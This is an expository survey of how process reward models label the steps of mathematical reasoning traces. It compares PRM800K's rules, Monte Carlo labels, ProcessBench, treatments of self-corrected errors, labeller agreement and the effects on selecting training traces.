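Lightman and colleagues define a step as neutral if it is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and contains only computations that are easy to verify. A step is positive if it also makes progress, and negative in all other cases. Elsewhere in the paper, they instead describe neutral as a label for ambiguous steps, such as those that are subtly misleading or suggest something technically valid but poor.

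OpenAI released the full instructions to labellers, which call the three labels Great, Okay and Bad. They ask for more than truth:

- A labeller should need no more than about 30 seconds to verify a Great step. A step that takes pencil and paper to check is Bad even if it is true.
- A sensible attempt in the wrong direction can still be Great, unless it is obviously hopeless. OpenAI wanted the model to learn to recover from such attempts.
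- Stalling is Okay. If the task is to find the last digit of 2^10000, the first few powers of 2 are Great, but somewhere between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰ the labeller should switch to Okay, because the solution ought to have noticed the pattern by then.

Under the first rule, a labeller might well reject the published proof about the rotating line because it skips a step. A standard meant for model output would therefore penalise much expert writing.

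One example in the instructions shows how to label an omission. The problem is to solve x² + x = 0. The first step, x(x + 1) = 0, is rated Great. The second step, that dividing by x gives x + 1 = 0 if x is not 0, is true, so it is rated Great or perhaps Okay. The third step gives the answer x = −1 and is rated Bad, because the solution left out the case x = 0. The labeller can penalise the omission only at the end, since the solution could still have covered that case after the second step.

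#### Why labelling stops at the first error

In the first phase, which produced about 5% of OpenAI's labels, labellers rated several possible next steps and the solution continued from a good one. This often led to long runs of reasonable steps that made little progress. In the second phase, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and labelling ended at the first step rated negative.

Lightman and colleagues also stopped at the first mistake because they wanted to compare step labels with labels based on the final answer. Both kinds of label show whether a solution contains a mistake, and step labels add only the location of the first one. Labelling later steps would have given step labels a larger advantage. Stopping also keeps the amount of labelling work similar, because without a final answer to check against, judging a whole solution means looking for its first mistake anyway.

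The rule discards a lot of correct work. In one solution from the released data, the model has to find the greatest common factor of 20! (the product of the numbers from 1 to 20) and 200,000. Its third step factorises 200,000 as 2⁹ · 5⁴ instead of 2⁶ · 5⁵, and the PRM800K labels stop there. Eleven of the thirteen remaining steps are correct, because they factorise 20! and explain how to compare the two results. Uesato and colleagues' rule would mark all thirteen "incorrect".

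PRM800K also contains hardly any repaired errors. In the first phase, solutions did not continue from a step the labeller had marked as bad, and in the second, labellers stopped at the first bad step. The instructions allow a Great step to point out an earlier mistake, but only one the labeller had missed.

### Whether the right answer is still within reach

Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labeller with a sampling procedure. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To label step i, a model continues the solution from there N times and reaches the answers a₁ to a_N. With a* for the correct answer, there are two possible labels:

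$$y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*] \qquad\qquad y_i^{\text{hard}} = \max_j\, \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

The soft label is the share of continuations that succeed. The hard label is 1 if at least one succeeds and 0 otherwise. This approach is called Monte Carlo estimation. Wang, Li and colleagues used hard labels with eight continuations per step and labelled about 440,000 solutions without human help.

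The labels contain useful information, whatever they measure. Rewarding each step with the resulting PRM raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Reinforcement learning with a reward model that scores only the finished solution gave 81.8% and 31.3%, and rejection sampling gave 79.0% and 29.9%.

The soft label estimates how likely one particular model is to succeed from a given point, so it does not directly measure whether a step is true. It is close to what the previous section called the usefulness of a trace. A first step consisting only of "the answer is 12" would therefore get a nearly perfect label if 12 is correct.

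Hard labels can be wrong in both directions. Suppose a step is correct, but the problem is so difficult that the model finishes it on only 5% of attempts. The chance that all eight continuations fail is 0.95⁸, or about 66%, so the correct step will usually get a 0. Now suppose a step is false, but the model notices and repairs the error on 25% of attempts. The chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.75^8 \approx 0.90$$

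so the false step will usually get a 1. With 64 continuations, the correct step would almost always get the right label, but the false one would almost always get the wrong label.

The labels also depend on which model writes the continuations. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) had two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, label the steps of the same 1,000 solutions. The models agreed on 79% of steps, and less often in longer solutions. Longer solutions also take more compute to label. Labelling about a million steps with eight continuations each took roughly 23,000 GPU hours, or 1.4 GPU minutes per step.

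It is cheaper to compare each step with a reference solution. *AutoPRM* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) breaks a problem into subquestions and counts a step as correct if its result matches the reference answer to that subquestion. This works only if the solution follows the same route as the reference. A trace that lists 10, 18, 26 and so on up to 98 never states a range for k, so it would have no result to compare with the reference range. Uesato and colleagues found that human labels trained a better reward model than an earlier method that matched intermediate results.

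### Locating the earliest error

*ProcessBench* applies the first-error idea to testing. *ProcessBench* (2024) contains 3,400 solutions, mostly to competition problems, for which people marked the earliest wrong step or recorded that there was none. A model has to do the same. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) gives the score as the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions with an error (A_e) and one on solutions without (A_c):

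$$F_1 = \frac{2 A_e A_c}{A_e + A_c}$$

A model that approves everything has A_e = 0 and therefore scores 0.

The annotations also show how often a final-answer filter accepts flawed traces. Among solutions with the correct answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest set. The share was higher on harder problems for every model that wrote solutions. A developer who collects traces for olympiad problems by checking only answers can therefore expect roughly a third to a half of them to contain an error. These figures include errors that the solution later corrects.

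PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels do badly on this test. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 128,000 traces with such labels, and it averaged 30.4. On Omni-MATH, it correctly located the earliest error in only 12.9% of faulty solutions. Part of the problem is that Monte Carlo labels can count a false step as correct if the right answer can still be reached from it, whereas the test counts that step as an error.

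The reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, the best open model in the original tests, did much better than the PRMs. When prompted to criticise each step, it found errors about as well as GPT-4o but not as well as o1-mini, according to the survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025).

### Traces that correct themselves

Some annotation software still builds in the first-error assumption. *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, the documentation for the labelling tool Potato, describes a mode that automatically marks every step after the first error as incorrect. It recommends this mode for users who assume that an error is unrecoverable. Another mode lets annotators rate each step independently.

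Yang, He and colleagues tested how existing PRMs handle repaired errors. They built two sets of solutions with correct final answers, one where every step was right and one where each solution made an error and then fixed it, and measured how often each PRM accepted the solutions. The last two columns come from a separate test on single steps. Precision is the share of accepted steps that are correct, and recall is the share of correct steps that the PRM accepts.

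| PRM | Accepted, error-free | Accepted, self-corrected | Step precision | Step recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.634 | 0.972 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.863 | 0.376 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.936 | 0.351 |

All three models accepted fewer of the self-corrected solutions. Qwen's PRM seems to cope best, but this may be mainly because it overlooks the errors in them. In the step-level results, it accepts almost every correct step, but more than a third of the steps it accepts are wrong. The two stricter models may be rejecting self-corrected solutions for containing a false step. That would be consistent with the models' training, since such solutions fail the first-error standard even if the answer is right.

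The labels alone do not determine how strict a PRM is. Yang, He and colleagues also trained their own model on the public Math-Shepherd data, and it had a recall of 0.994, compared with 0.376 for the released Math-Shepherd model. Differences between two PRMs are therefore weak evidence about the labelling standards behind them.

#### Error propagation and error cessation

Yang, He and colleagues propose two rules for the steps after an error:

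- Error propagation: a step is incorrect if it builds on earlier incorrect steps and neither corrects them nor introduces a new approach.
- Error cessation: a step is correct if it fixes the earlier mistake, or starts a new approach that is free of errors.

A reasoning model applied these rules to 1.7 million samples, and the team trained a PRM on the result. On the single-step test, the PRM had a precision of 0.850 and a recall of 0.806, a better balance than any alternative. The test labels came from OpenAI's o1 model and human annotation. They credit correct steps after an error, which favours a PRM trained to do the same. A fairer comparison is how often the PRM picked a right answer from 64 attempts at a problem. It did so on 81.6% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 77.8% for the next best PRM. On AIME 2024, it and Math-Shepherd's PRM each picked a right answer for 8 of the 30 problems.

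The two rules do not cover every step. For example, in the problem about 20!, the steps that factorise 20! do not build on the wrong factorisation of 200,000, correct it, or start a new approach. A sensible judge would still call them correct.

#### Discounting later repairs

Xie and colleagues keep Monte Carlo sampling but change what counts as a success. A language model checks each continuation that reaches the right answer, and if a later step explicitly corrects the step being labelled, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. Suppose the step is "k runs from 0 to 12", which is the wrong range. A continuation that includes "wait, k starts at 1" and reaches the right answer, 12, would no longer count in the step's favour.

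They compared both kinds of label with PRM800K's human labels, using seven Qwen models to write the continuations. The original labels matched the human ones on 61.0 to 66.5% of steps, and the corrected labels on 66.7 to 71.0%. In the most improved case, F1 rose from 0.521 to 0.709. Correction helped, but many errors remained. About 73% of all steps in PRM800K are correct, so if the test subset had a similar mix, labelling every step correct would have matched the human labels more often than either method did.

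The correction removes only one kind of false label. If a continuation miscounts thirteen values as twelve, it reaches the right answer without correcting the wrong range, which is still labelled correct. The method also doesn't fix the labels of correct steps from which the model cannot complete the solution. For those, Xie and colleagues retrain the PRM several times and replace any label that differs strongly from the PRM's prediction. On ProcessBench, the average score rose from 30.4 to 44.3 with the corrected labels and to 57.4 with the retraining.

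#### Judging what is left after a retraction

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, return to labels for the trace so far. Let e_t be 1 if the first t steps contain an error and 0 if they do not. An error never disappears from this record, so

$$e_{t+1} \ge e_t$$

and a whole solution is only as good as its worst step. They train a PRM from final answers alone by assuming that a wrong answer means at least one wrong step and a right answer means none. The ProcessBench figures show how often the second assumption fails on hard problems.

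It also fails when a trace corrects itself. Because the remainder trace ends in the right answer, this training would lower the estimated chance of an error at every step, including "k runs from 0 to 12". Jia and colleagues restrict their main argument to reasoning without self-correction, and write that "a simple conceptual transformation" extends it to backtracking. One natural transformation would be to delete whatever the trace has retracted and judge what is left. After step 4 of the remainder trace, this would delete steps 2 and 3, and the rest of the argument would be sound. In the problem about 20!, no step retracts the wrong factorisation, so every later stage would still count as faulty.

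#### The remainder trace under each standard

The steps are "the numbers have the form 8k + 2", "k runs from 0 to 12", "so there are 13", the correction that k starts at 1, and "so there are 12".

| Standard | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First major mistake | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| PRM800K, second phase | Positive | Negative | No label | No label | No label |
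| *ProcessBench* | – | Earliest error | – | – | – |
| Match with a reference solution | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect | Correct | Correct |
| Monte Carlo, hard, if the model never repairs errors | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo, hard, if it sometimes does | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo, repairs discounted | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Error propagation and cessation | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect | Correct | Correct |
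| Errors in the trace so far | No error | Error | Error | Error | Error |
| The same, without retracted steps | No error | Error | Error | No error | No error |

The Monte Carlo rows assume that the model solves the problem at least once in eight attempts when it continues from a correct step, and that it never reaches 12 by a lucky miscount. The reference-matching row assumes that the reference solution first gives the range of k and then counts.

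Step 1 counts as correct under all the standards, while steps 2 and 3 count as correct only under Monte Carlo labelling with a model that can repair errors. The standards differ mainly on steps 4 and 5, which are true and useful but come after a mistake.

### Do the labellers agree?

Even with one standard, two judges may give different labels. Raw agreement can mislead here, because two judges who both mark nearly everything as correct will agree by chance most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance,

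$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The first two rows below come from people who labelled GSM8K solutions for Uesato and colleagues. The others come from *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026), which compared two models, QwQ-32B and Claude Opus 4.7, on 500 steps from a system that answers factual questions with a search engine.

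| Judges | Task | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Find the first wrong step, on hard problems | 92% | 0.915 |
| People | Decide whether a trace with a right answer is free of errors | 87% | 0.34 |
| Two models | Judge answers | 91% | 0.82 |
| Two models | Judge search queries | 77% | 0.52 |
| Two models | Judge reasoning steps | 56% | 0.12 |
| Two models | All 500 steps | 81% | 0.61 |

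People agree very well about where a wrong solution first goes wrong, but much less about whether a solution with the right answer contains a mistake, which is what someone choosing training traces needs to know. Uesato and colleagues explain that a wrong answer usually has a fairly clear cause, while errors behind a right answer are subtler. Raters also rarely report mistakes in right-answer solutions, which lowers kappa because it raises the agreement expected by chance. An agreement of 87% and a kappa of 0.34 imply a chance agreement of about 80%, which fits each rater objecting to only about one trace in nine.

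They estimated that 3.4% of their best model's right answers came with a faulty trace. The figure is 0.0% if an error counts only when both raters see it, and 6.8% if one rater is enough. Some objections were also trivial. One annotator rejected a trace because of a blank line before the final answer.

The kappa of 0.12 calls for even more caution because it comes from only 50 steps, the judges were models, and the task was not mathematics. Its standard error is about 0.14, so the true value could be zero or well above 0.12. Kim and colleagues attribute the low value to how hard it is to decide whether a thought adds "new useful information", which their standard requires. That standard labels every step bad by default, so a step that merely restates something stays bad, whereas PRM800K would label it neutral. Judges seem to disagree more about whether a step is useful than about whether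 it is false.

OpenAI checked its labellers' answers against those of its own researchers, not against other labellers' answers. Candidates labelled 30 test questions and had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time.

### What each standard would select for training

To choose training traces with these standards, developers would first have to combine the step scores into one score per trace. Suppose a PRM scores individual steps almost perfectly and gives the remainder trace 0.95, 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 and 0.95. Lightman and colleagues multiply the scores, which gives 0.002. Wang, Li and colleagues take the lowest, 0.05. Yang, He and colleagues take the last, 0.95. With the first two methods, a developer would discard the trace however accurately the PRM scored the correction.

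The table shows what would probably happen to four kinds of trace, each with a correct final answer, assuming the lowest score is used for the first three standards and the last score for the fourth.

| Trace | First mistake | PRM800K | Monte Carlo, hard | Propagation and cessation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An error, then its correction | Discard | Discard | Keep, if the model can repair errors | Keep |
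| Two errors that cancel out | Discard | Discard | Keep, if the model is sometimes lucky | Discard |
| A sensible approach, later dropped | Unclear | Keep | Usually keep | Keep |
| A true step that is hard to verify | Keep | Discard | Usually keep | Keep |

A filter based on the first mistake would produce traces something like textbook solutions, without any self-correction. PRM800K's standard would keep exploration and remove unexplained leaps. Monte Carlo labels would favour any step that helps the sampling model reach the right answer, even by luck. Only the rules on propagation and cessation distinguish a repaired error from a lucky one, but taking the last score would allow any number of errors before the repair. None of the four would reliably remove the long re-checking of right answers common in reasoning models' traces, though under PRM800K's instructions, labellers should reject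 steps that go in circles.

#### Using the good steps in wrong traces

A second team led by the same first author used these rules on training data. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) first compared training on 19,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces with right answers and training on 19,000 with wrong answers to the same questions. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 52.75% on AIME 2024 after training on the first set and 41.67% after training on the second. On AIME 2025, the scores were 39.42% and 34.00%. The instruction-tuned version of the model, without this training, scored 10.00% and 13.33%. Training on wrong traces thus produced most of the gain that training on right ones did, but the results were clearly worse, unlike in Nvidia's experiment with 50 traces.

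The team then tried to keep the correct steps in the wrong traces. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a PRM judged each step, and a step counted as correct only if both accepted it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every token of a wrong attempt gets the same penalty. If 75% of the attempts at a question succeed, that penalty is 0.75 in this method. For correct steps, the team multiplied the penalty by a factor β between −1 and 1. A β of 0.5 halves the penalty, and a negative β turns it into a reward. This gave better results on AIME and a programming test than several methods that treat all steps of a wrong attempt alike. Requiring both judges to accept a step also worked better than relying on either one alone.

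#### Human and model traces, judged by their steps

Most comparisons between human-written and model-written traces measure only how often the final answer is right. Uesato and colleagues also counted trace errors, meaning right answers with at least one wrong step. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model either on GSM8K's human solutions or on traces it generated itself, starting from five worked examples. The self-generated traces were kept only if their final answers were right. The trained model then wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model trained on final answers chose one. The ranges show the results when both raters must see the error and when one is enough.

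| Training traces | Choice of solution | Wrong answers | Trace errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7%) |
| Human-written | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) |
| The model's own | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8%) |
| Human-written | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3%) |

The two kinds of training trace are almost equal when judged by the final answer, but the human solutions have about half as many trace errors in one comparison and a third as many in the other. This fits with filtering by answer, which leaves in the training set traces that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

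The ranges overlap, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The raters could also see the human-written solution, which may have made steps in the same style easier to accept. The model's own traces came from a 2022 model that started from five examples, and later models make fewer mistakes on problems this easy. But ProcessBench suggests that on harder problems, filtering traces by their answers still lets many faulty ones through.
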